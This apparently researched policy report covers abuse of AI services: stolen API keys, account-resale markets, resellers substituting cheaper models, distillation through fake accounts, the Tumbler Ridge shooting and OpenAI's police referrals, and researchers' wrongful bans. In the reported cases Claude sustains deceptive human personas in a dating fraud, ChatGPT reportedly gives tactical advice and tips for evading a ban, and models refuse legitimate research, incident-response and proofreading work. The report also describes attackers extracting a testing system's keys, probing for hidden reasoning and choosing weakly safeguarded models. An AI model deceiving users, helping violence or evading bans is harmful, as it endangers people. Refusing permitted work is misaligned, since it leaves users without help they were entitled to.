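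In its September 2026 report, Anthropic notes that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it to get computing power at someone else's expense. The key also helps hide the thief's identity, because the activity is logged under the owner's account.

### From exposure to revocation

Thieves most often get keys that their owners have exposed by accident. Developers leave them in published code, phone apps, websites and chatbots, where anyone can find them. One French-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic suspects of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters, ran software that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys of all kinds. Thieves also attack the tools that companies use to reach AI models. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised LiteLLM, a popular program for sending requests to several AI providers. Google Threat Intelligence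 Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) warned that this could expose many AI keys.

The stolen access then goes on sale. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that sellers openly advertise stolen session tokens (temporary codes that keep a user logged in), along with software that checks whether they still work. The security company Sysdig describes a marketplace called silver.inc that resells access through Telegram and Discord. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* puts its discount at 40–60%, so a buyer might pay $500 for $1,000 worth of use while the account's owner is billed the full $1,000.

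Revoking a key doesn't always end the theft. Some criminals pose as discount resellers and persuade customers to install a program that looks like Claude Code but copies every login on the computer. When a victim resets a stolen login, the program sends the thief the new one, so revocation doesn't help until the victim removes the program. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold "cheap Claude access" that was actually another company's model, and stole the buyers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

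Two cases reported by Anthropic give some idea of how long thieves can keep using stolen keys. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service and continued an attack on a nonprofit. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist pursued 42 targets and broke into at least 14.

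The hacktivist's software rotated among several stolen keys, so the month isn't the lifetime of a single key. The rotation also helped the requests blend in with those of the keys' owners. Both cases come from a collection of notable misuse, so a typical stolen key may last much less time.

The average number of working keys a thief has equals the number found per day multiplied by the days each one lasts. Suppose a thief finds a working key every three days on average, at random times. If keys last three weeks, the thief has seven on average and is almost never without one. If they last a week, the thief has about two and is without one 10% of the time. If they last a day, the thief is without one 72% of the time. Cutting a key's life from three weeks to two would therefore barely affect this thief, but cutting it to a day would stop most of the thief's work.

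Key owners are best placed to notice a theft, because they know what their software normally does. Auth0, a login company, advises them to measure their typical use of AI models first, since thieves often imitate it. An owner who gives each application its own key and a low spending limit loses less when one leaks, and can revoke that key without stopping the other applications.

Cloud hosts can replace permanent keys with credentials that expire within hours. Sites that host code can scan newly published files for strings that look like keys and alert the provider. The provider can revoke an exposed key automatically, since a key that anyone can read is unsafe whether or not a thief has found it. When the only evidence is an unusual pattern of use, the provider can slow the traffic or block unfamiliar network addresses while it contacts the owner. This harms a legitimate business much less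 than revoking its key.

Companies that test AI models have to be especially careful with their keys. A Russian-speaking criminal tricked one AI company's automated testing system into handing over its keys, then tried similar methods on about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed. Anthropic says other groups have tried to reach restricted models through outside evaluators and trusted access programs. Providers therefore have a security reason to keep such programs small, even if every researcher in them is honest.

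### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Because revoking stolen keys does nothing to the people who stole them, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 over abuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a group the company calls Storm-2139 collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources, got around the service's safeguards and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images, including nonconsensual images of celebrities. A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on.

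In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses the group of making thousands of harmful images and brings claims under laws on computer intrusion, copyright and racketeering. Microsoft had also identified someone in Illinois but dropped its claims against that person in case prosecutors brought charges.

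Microsoft says the case created a powerful deterrent, citing how members of the group reacted. They speculated on their own channels about who the defendants were, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Some posted the lawyers' personal details. The lawsuit clearly frightened people, which key revocation is unlikely to do. But Microsoft gives no count of stolen keys or illicit requests before and after the seizure, and frightened people may become more careful instead of stopping.

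The business could also continue after losing one website. One informant told the lawyers about a proxy (a server that passes on users' requests) with more than 3,500 users. The complaint says that several defendants' software worked with other companies' models, so those defendants could have carried on with keys stolen from those companies' customers. Three of the accused users did not appear to have used their stolen access to make prohibited content. They may just have wanted cheap AI, which many other resellers offer.

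Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a later summary of the company's cases, mentions no arrests or convictions over Storm-2139, though it lists arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for two other groups. It also covers Storm-1152, a Vietnamese operation that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts. After Microsoft seized the operation's infrastructure and improved detection, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%. Court action can evidently reduce the supply of accounts when one seller is that large. There is no comparable figure for stolen AI keys.

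### The market in resold access

Many resellers open accounts themselves or buy them from people who do, rather than depending only on theft. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes a market of "transfer stations", overseas servers that forward customers' requests to Claude from the reseller's accounts and return the answers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the customers include professors, students, hobbyists and tech workers as well as AI companies. They pay through WeChat or Alipay, usually 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) for $1 worth of use. Qian puts the usual discount at 70–90%.

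Resellers can charge low prices because they collect the free credit that new accounts receive, misuse educational discounts, buy other people's unused quotas, and divide a single flat-rate subscription among many customers. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* also lists credits meant for start-ups. Willison (2026), summarizing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds unprotected customer-support chatbots, stolen credit cards, and payments that buyers later reverse through their bank. Qian, who relied partly on informal conversations, could not establish how much of the supply comes from stolen cards.

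Few participants run the whole chain. One business registers accounts in bulk, another supplies phone numbers for sign-up checks, and the transfer station deals with customers. If a provider bans a station's accounts, the other businesses and the customers remain, and Qian reports that a replacement can be running within hours.

Government-linked hackers use the same methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed one group linked to China trying to use a public script that automatically passes sign-up checks, registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Another, which has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, used software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. If one provider bans the group's accounts, the group still has its accounts with the others. Google doesn't say how many accounts were involved or how long they lasted, so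 its findings can't be used to estimate how much the bans slowed either group.

Bans can still make some of this business unprofitable. The blogger gogoduck912 writes that a $200 monthly Claude subscription is worth thousands of dollars at API prices, and that about half of the operators make their money from the difference. If a subscription provides $3,000 worth of use and a reseller sells it evenly over 30 days at 14% of API prices, the reseller takes in $420 and breaks even after about 14 days. If Anthropic also demands identification and the reseller buys someone's identity for $30, breaking even takes about 16 days. A reseller banned after one week would lose more than $100 in either case.

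So banning accounts faster works better against this type of reseller than making sign-up moderately more expensive. This isn't true of someone using a stolen card or key, who has no subscription fee to recover. Providers can also remove the price difference. According to gogoduck912, one such change made the subscription resellers' business collapse within a week.

### What resellers actually deliver

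The advertised discounts exaggerate how cheap the leading models are, because some resellers seem to supply something other than the model they advertise. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with questions that the official models usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different results from the official version of at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more.

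The sample was small and not random, and the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Altered instructions or settings could also explain some of the wrong answers, so the test does not prove that a reseller substituted another model. Wu and colleagues also found that, for identical requests, five resellers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) than the official service did. At one reseller where they could check the account balance, the charges included the extra tokens.

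Some of the customers are academic researchers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of these researchers worked in places such as China, where some of the official services are unavailable. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the resellers, and four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote.

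They examined three of these resellers in detail. Of the 24 model connections they tested, 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The resellers' scores for harmful answers ranged from well below the official model's to nearly twice as high. A safety researcher who relied on such a service could report a flaw the named model doesn't have, or miss one it does have.

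Restricting access has the indirect cost of pushing some users to resellers. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a user in China says that Anthropic's crackdown on people using VPNs, which disguise a user's location, left resellers as a "lifeline" to advanced models. These users get a less reliable service, and Anthropic can no longer connect their requests to individual accounts because it sees only the reseller.

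### The dating-app network

The Chinese studio behind the fake dating apps, described in the previous section, also got access to Claude through resellers. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas and about 2.36 million messages over two weeks in April 2026. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to do what Claude could not, such as live video calls. The apps claimed everyone was human, and users bought coins to keep chatting.

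Claude almost never broke character, even in the few sampled cases where its internal reasoning identified the harm. The fraud was easier to recognize from the accounts than from the conversations. Anthropic says the vast majority of the accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which its general measures against fake accounts often disrupt. Those measures can shut down a fraud like this even if nobody understands the purpose of the messages.

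Anthropic banned the throwaway organizations and the accounts held directly by the studio's employees. But the studio could connect its apps to another model, so Anthropic also sent information to Apple and Google. If their stores remove the apps, the studio loses its customers whichever model writes the messages. The studio had prepared for the stores' scrutiny by varying the code across more than 20 apps and changing the interface during store reviews.

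### Copying models through fake accounts

The best measurements of what happens after a ban come from distillation, in which a company trains one AI model on another's answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when a rival secretly collects answers on an industrial scale to copy a model's abilities. Such a rival needs so many answers that it must keep returning after each ban, and the provider can count the traffic.

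In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' traffic with unrelated customers' requests. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

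By September, Anthropic had found a much larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. They used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Banning the pool had little effect, because the operators had thousands more accounts ready and quickly moved their traffic to them. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 to Alibaba, an average of about 1.6 million a day.

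The number of accounts is a poor measure of a campaign's size. The last column of this table shows Anthropic's counts of exchanges divided by its counts of accounts and by the length of the period.

| Company | Period | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
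| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 10 days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

Moonshot's accounts each handled about as much traffic as a casual user might, so a limit on individual accounts would not have caught them. The provider has to notice that the accounts belong together. Zhipu got more than twice as many exchanges from a twentieth of the accounts. (The Moonshot row covers only one stream of requests, and its accounts may have carried other traffic as well.)

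That stream came from Moonshot's own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded their requests to Claude, presented the answers as the work of its Kimi model, and kept at least some of them for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with some of its users. Both companies had appeared in the February disclosure, but neither exposure nor bans had made them stop. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February, then counted 12.1 million in two weeks of July. For Moonshot, the figure rose from 3.4 million to 23 million in three months. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the February figures don't specify the periods they cover.

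Other companies got Claude's answers without running networks of fake accounts themselves. SenseTime bought records of conversations from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that people used to reach Claude. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, and the reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect the exchanges for training. A company that buys old conversations has no account to ban, so the provider would have to stop the resellers that record them.

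### When safeguards made a model less useful

Zhipu's researchers tried to copy hacking skills by turning public data about software flaws into exercises and collecting solutions from other companies' models. They first tried Anthropic's Fable, but its stricter cybersecurity safeguards made the answers so much less useful that Zhipu gave up on it. Zhipu employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

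Fresh accounts did not help Zhipu here, because the same request-level blocks applied to each of them. In the re-entry model, the safeguards lowered *v*, the value of using an account, whereas a ban can only raise the cost of replacing one. But the attempt moved elsewhere, as the life-sciences platform's biology requests did. Protecting one model encourages people to use the least protected model that is good enough.

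More generally, Anthropic has tried to make Claude's answers less valuable to copy. Users now see a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full reasoning. One company responded by testing more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the full reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

### Doubts about the accusations

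Anthropic has a commercial and political interest in these accusations. It competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February disclosure it argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, information from industry partners. It says some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description of it.

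OpenAI has made a similar complaint, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI is also a competitor, but its account makes it less likely that Anthropic misread its own logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that a US intelligence advisory also named six Chinese firms, and that Beijing rejected the claims. Anthropic's report does not include replies from the companies.

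The figures also don't measure how much the rival models improved, because an exchange might provide valuable training data, serve a customer or help an engineer write ordinary code. Qian argues that most people who buy from resellers just want to use Claude, and that Anthropic and the White House are wrong to portray the market as something a few Chinese laboratories designed for distillation. Those customers' demand for resold accounts would continue even if enforcement stopped every laboratory from distilling.

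### Banning networks, checking identities and sharing warnings

Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind a group of suspicious accounts before acting, so that it can ban the whole network at once. The Twitter experiment supports this approach, and Alibaba's second pool shows how important it is to find the spare accounts. But the copying continues while Anthropic investigates. A network ban also cuts off all of the reseller's customers, including students and programmers whose only offense is buying access in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell it.

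When Anthropic detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require the account's owner to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest users from verification, but it also misses some of the users it is meant to catch. Qian mentions that she can still use Claude in mainland China through a VPN connection to Singapore without being asked to verify her identity.

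Resellers can also pass the checks. Qian describes resellers using AI-generated documents, and agents who travel to poorer countries and pay people to verify accounts in person. In an earlier black market, iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya for the identity project Worldcoin sold for less than $30. People who sell their identity may suffer later if a buyer also uses it to open a fraudulent bank account. A limit of one or two accounts per identity, like the one Maleki and colleagues suggest, would force a reseller with 5,000 accounts to find thousands of people.

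Measures against this fraud also burden honest researchers. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups because fraudsters exploited these routes most often. Cheap or special access attracts resellers for the same reason it helps students and small laboratories. Stricter checks may allow these programs to continue, but independent researchers without a university address will probably find the checks hardest to pass.

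Sharing information helps providers address abuse that spans several companies, which none of them can fix alone. The software that Google Threat Intelligence Group described pools accounts from three providers, and Zhipu moved between two American companies' models. If one provider shares a reseller's network addresses and payment patterns, the others can look for that reseller before it shifts its traffic to them. Anthropic says it shares such technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

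A mistaken warning would spread the same way. A researcher who tests a safeguard by sending thousands of similar prompts through several accounts can look much like someone running a distillation campaign. If every provider acted on the first one's suspicion, the researcher could lose access to all the leading models at once and have to appeal to each company separately. Providers can reduce this risk by treating a shared warning as a reason to investigate and by telling one another when an appeal succeeds.

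## Bans over violence and weapons queries, and the decision to tell police

A provider can also warn the police about a user, and a mistaken warning may harm the user far more than losing an account would. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence but decided not to tell the police. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself.

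### The first account and the second

The main record of OpenAI's decisions is a letter that its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), sent to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on February 26. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the usage policies and whether to refer it to law enforcement. They found a violation and banned the account. But O'Leary wrote that, from what OpenAI could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for a referral.

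OpenAI's published rule was similar. Reviewers could refer a case to police if it involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. It is hard to establish from chat logs alone that a threat is imminent, because a person can write about killing for months without mentioning a date.

The shooter opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for recognizing banned users who return, but it missed the new account. The company found the account only after the shooter's name became public, and then gave it to the police. The timing suggests that the name was enough to find it. If so, OpenAI might have been able to link the two accounts earlier, though O'Leary did not explain what identified the second account.

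Several months before the letter, OpenAI worked with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts to loosen its criteria for referring accounts to police. It can now refer an account even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

Several months before February 26 is also before the attack, so OpenAI had apparently revised its criteria, or was revising them, when the attack happened. O'Leary did not mention any review of older bans under the new criteria. Such a review might have caught this case, and it need not take much work, since the accounts that people have already read and banned for violence are a small fraction of those that software flags.

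O'Leary promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of returning users, giving priority to the most dangerous, and periodically check the thresholds that trigger automated flags. OpenAI would also set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police. The letter set no targets for these measures. OpenAI has since said it has improved its detection of repeat violators, but has not published how many it catches.

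### Apology, lawsuits and a Canadian bill

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in California that month, and students and school staff filed 30 more in September. Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

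The province sued on September 21. Its central allegation is that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the other claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

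The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, points out that OpenAI's threshold is only an internal standard, so a case that falls short of it does not prove that the company had no legal duty to report. The court must decide whether the threshold itself was careful enough. The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that accepted and reinforced violent thinking. That claim could succeed even if the court finds that OpenAI had no duty to alert anyone.

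Much of what the public knows about the chats comes from a *Mother Jones* article by Mark Follman, who told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's ChatGPT history. He reported that ChatGPT gave tactical advice about mass killing and, when the shooter mentioned the earlier ban, suggested how to avoid another. According to paNOW's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the article does not disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on it.

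| Claim | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the first account in June 2025 and did not tell police | OpenAI | Acknowledged |
| OpenAI found the second account only after the killings | OpenAI | Acknowledged |
| Some safety staff wanted to alert police | *The Wall Street Journal* | Reported; OpenAI confirms that staff considered a referral |
| Leaders rejected the reviewers' recommendation to tell police | British Columbia and other plaintiffs | Unproven; OpenAI denies that particular executives took part |
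| ChatGPT gave the shooter tactical advice | *Mother Jones* | Reported from undisclosed sources |
| A call to police could have prevented the attack | British Columbia | Unproven |

More of the record will soon be public, because a California judge has ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (CP24, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The conversations should show how specific the threats were and how the model answered, but finding out why OpenAI decided against a referral will require internal records, which the plaintiffs are also seeking.

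The chats may not show whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account. Follman asked OpenAI this but did not get an answer, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). If the systems did flag it, the failure lay in what happened afterwards. Otherwise, the software failed to detect a user it had detected before, who, according to Follman, was still asking about school shootings on the day of the attack.

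Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence. An advocate quoted in paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) said its effect would depend on how the details were worked out. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, thought the bill fell short, and after reading the *Mother Jones* article she also asked for changes to the Criminal Code. The RCMP was still investigating the shootings in late September.

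### How a ban can end useful monitoring

Reporting threats to police only when they are imminent works badly with banning accounts immediately. When reviewers find a threat serious but not yet imminent, the ban closes the account where they would have seen that change. The provider then can't tell whether the person is becoming more or less dangerous, and the police don't know about them.

In this case the shooter's later messages still passed through OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI had lost the link between them and the earlier review. A reviewer of the second account could have learned of the ban only from the chats, in which the shooter reportedly mentioned it. An ambiguous threat from a new account might look much worse to a reviewer who knows that the same person has already been banned.

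Instead of banning such accounts, OpenAI could leave them open, have the model refuse anything dangerous, and assign someone to read the conversations. It learned more about the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi because the user kept writing after a refusal. But this approach is much harder to defend when the user may be planning to kill people. The refusals would have to hold for months, and in Tumbler Ridge they reportedly did not. The company would also be secretly reading a troubled person's conversations with no power to intervene except through the police. Reviewers who are worried enough to keep watching an account probably have enough grounds to refer it to the police.

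Some measures milder than a ban preserve more of the provider's connection with the user. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, describes changes that OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A paused user can return later to the same account and its history, whereas a banned user would have to open a new account.

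Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Parents can watch the teenager offline, but the alerts don't cover adults or users who haven't linked their accounts. For most users, a ban remains private. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it handles most enforcement, including bans for violence, directly with the user.

### Queries about poisons and biological weapons

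*The Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2026 on accounts suspended over queries about poisons and biological weapons. The imminence test works even less well for these queries than for talk of shootings. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may need months or years, so the danger can be serious and credible long before it is imminent. Someone planning a poisoning may need only one fact and may get it without mentioning a victim.

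The innocent explanations are also more varied. Crime writers, toxicologists, farmers and parents whose child has swallowed something all ask which doses are lethal. A single question of this kind is very weak evidence. A long series of questions about obtaining a poison, hiding its taste and avoiding an autopsy is stronger evidence, but a novelist researching a detective story might ask the same questions.

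A provider can avoid judging intent by withholding the dangerous part of an answer from everyone, as Anthropic's classifiers do for some biology. OpenAI has moved in this direction for violence. It is removing practical information about weapons from teenagers' accounts even where there is no sign of violent intent, and it is giving all users less detail about past mass attacks, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Blocking an answer does not close anyone's account, but it takes a research tool away from a criminologist who studies how attackers obtained their guns. It also does nothing about a person who already has a plan, which is the case a referral to police is meant for.

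### How often OpenAI tells the police

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, about two a day. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support.

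One of these concerned a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest in about the third week of June, so OpenAI made this referral before the quarter it was reporting on. The other was a cyberstalking case in Florida.

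The farmer may have been about to kill a child, and if so, the referral was very valuable. But his lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI handed over only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the investigators could not see whether the model had encouraged him, misunderstood him or introduced the idea itself, which they needed to know to judge how serious he was.

OpenAI counts referrals separately from government requests for data. The table combines the figures for early 2026 with those in OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for the previous half-year.

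| Requests received by OpenAI | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For data without message content | 224 | 620 |
| For message content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 28 |

OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests in late 2025, but only one of the ten emergency requests. The 146 content requests in early 2026 average 73 a quarter, so OpenAI now seems to approach the police about users nearly three times as often as governments ask it for users' content. Governments generally need some legal process to get this content, whereas a referral starts with a decision inside the company.

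OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo found no commitment to include referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals that police considered a real threat after investigating. To report it, OpenAI would need police to share their findings, which they may be unwilling or legally unable to do.

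### Whether to refer more cases

The case for referring more cases to police is that they can visit the person, speak to the family and check for weapons, which a provider cannot do. They may also hold information that makes an ambiguous chat alarming. In Tumbler Ridge, the authorities had already had contact with the shooter several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. A tip from OpenAI would have added to that record, but it is much less clear that it would have prevented the attack, since those earlier contacts had not.

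Ten times as many referrals could still be manageable, at about 22 a day across all the countries OpenAI serves. But the base-rate problem described earlier is especially serious here, because very few people who write about killing go on to kill anyone. Most of the extra referrals would probably concern people who were angry, ill or writing fiction. An armed police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and in some countries a report about threats to officials could expose a dissident to persecution. Some people may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts and so miss any advice to seek help.

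Lawsuits give companies a reason to report too much. OpenAI faced 37 private claims and a suit from a provincial government after it did not report one account, while a wrongful referral is likely to harm one person, who may have little chance of suing an American company. In some countries, privacy law gives companies a reason to report less. In South Korea, 정 explains, a company that volunteers a user's conversations to investigators could face a dispute over whether the danger was urgent enough to justify it. 정 also says that a company that monitors its users may bear more responsibility than one that never looked. Courts could therefore encourage providers to monitor less, though it would be better for providers to settle in advance who decides whether to report and on what evidence.

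A modest widening of referrals to police seems justified. When trained reviewers have banned someone for apparently planning violence but disagree about a referral, a second opinion is worth the few hours it takes. The police should then receive the whole conversation, including the model's answers and any sign that it was fiction or a test. Sending them every automated flag would be much harder to justify.

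Researchers would still have reason to worry. OpenAI's reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and patterns of behavior over time, which should help a novelist whose account also contains 30 chapters of a thriller. The same method could count against someone testing whether ChatGPT will help plan a shooting, because a thorough test repeats the request hundreds of times. Under the older criteria, a tester could reduce the risk by leaving out any target or date. The newer criteria allow for dangerous users who leave those out too, so doing this now offers less protection. Users can appeal a mistaken ban through OpenAI's form, but the police may already have visited them by the time an appeal succeeds.

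## Researchers' accounts of suspension and blocked work

Providers' statistics do not separate researchers from other banned users, so most of the evidence about enforcement against researchers comes from the researchers themselves. Some test AI models for flaws, and others use the models to look for holes in ordinary software, investigate break-ins or design vaccines. The table lists the cases described in the most detail. In some, the provider closed an account, and in others the model refused to help but the account stayed open.

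| Who and when | Work | What happened | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reid Southen, an artist, by March 2024 | Testing whether Midjourney copies protected images | Midjourney banned Southen three times | None | No refunds |
| Doctoral candidate, date not given | Studying how language models' behavior changes | OpenAI closed the account | "Cyber Abuse" | OpenAI withdrew a warning within hours, but the account was still closed days later |
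| log4j, a security researcher, October 2026 | Taking apart the software of the researcher's own television | OpenAI closed the account | "Cyber Abuse" | Access restored after 11 days, with an apology |
| Hugging Face, summer 2026 | Investigating a break-in | American models refused many requests | Not reported | The company used a Chinese model |
| Vaccine researcher, date not given | Designing a vaccine against Lassa fever | ChatGPT and Claude limited their answers | Sensitive biology | The researcher used DeepSeek |
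| Doctoral student in immunology, date not given | Proofreading a manuscript | ChatGPT blocked the requests | Not reported | Registering with OpenAI did not help |

### Suspensions before 2025

The earliest collection of cases is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, from March 2024. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public interest research, and that Midjourney, which sells an image generator, had done so most often. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were, what the researchers had asked the models or whether any company reversed a suspension.

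Reid Southen, one of the paper's 23 authors, spoke openly about being banned from Midjourney. Southen had found that simple prompts could make it produce near-copies of copyrighted pictures, even when the user did not intend to copy anything. In an email to VentureBeat, Southen wrote that the first ban came within eight hours of investigating and posting the results, and that three bans had cost almost $300. Longpre and colleagues add that Midjourney gave no warning or justification, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

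Each ban therefore cost Southen about $100, many times what a spammer pays for a replacement account. A company with less at stake might react more mildly than Midjourney did, because Southen was investigating copyright and a damaging result could help someone sue the company. Midjourney's terms at the time warned users that if they knowingly infringed and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". According to Southen, Midjourney changed its terms shortly after the first ban to shift the blame for infringing images onto users.

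Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement against testers as often lax, although many researchers were nervous about testing its models. Of the seven AI companies whose policies they compared, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible appeals process. Anthropic has since added an appeals form.

### Bans for "Cyber Abuse"

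OpenAI has cited "Cyber Abuse" when banning people whose work had little in common. *Help! Banned (API + everything)* is an anonymous post on OpenAI's user forum by a self-described doctoral candidate in language model security, whose topics include sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to the candidate, academic prompts set off an automated flag, and OpenAI deactivated the account and almost immediately sent an automated message saying the decision was final. Some hours later, a specialist at OpenAI read the research logs and wrote that the company had "incorrectly issued a warning on your account". The account stayed closed, and nobody answered the candidate's further emails.

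The candidate blames a software fault that let the automated decision override the human one, but this is a guess. In the email, as quoted in the post, the specialist withdraws a warning but does not mention the deactivation, so OpenAI may have imposed two sanctions and reversed only one. A support representative promised to investigate and closed the public thread, so the outcome is unknown.

A recruiter for cybersecurity jobs describes a similar ban in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, also on OpenAI's forum. The recruiter had pasted candidates' résumés into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs in offensive security, where people break into systems with the owners' permission. This isn't research, but it suggests how the errors arise. These résumés probably mention many of the same tools and methods as a criminal's plan, though a person would see at once that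 they are résumés. OpenAI rejected the recruiter's appeal with a standard message. The recruiter doubts that a human read it, because other users had quoted an identical sentence, but human reviewers can send standard replies too.

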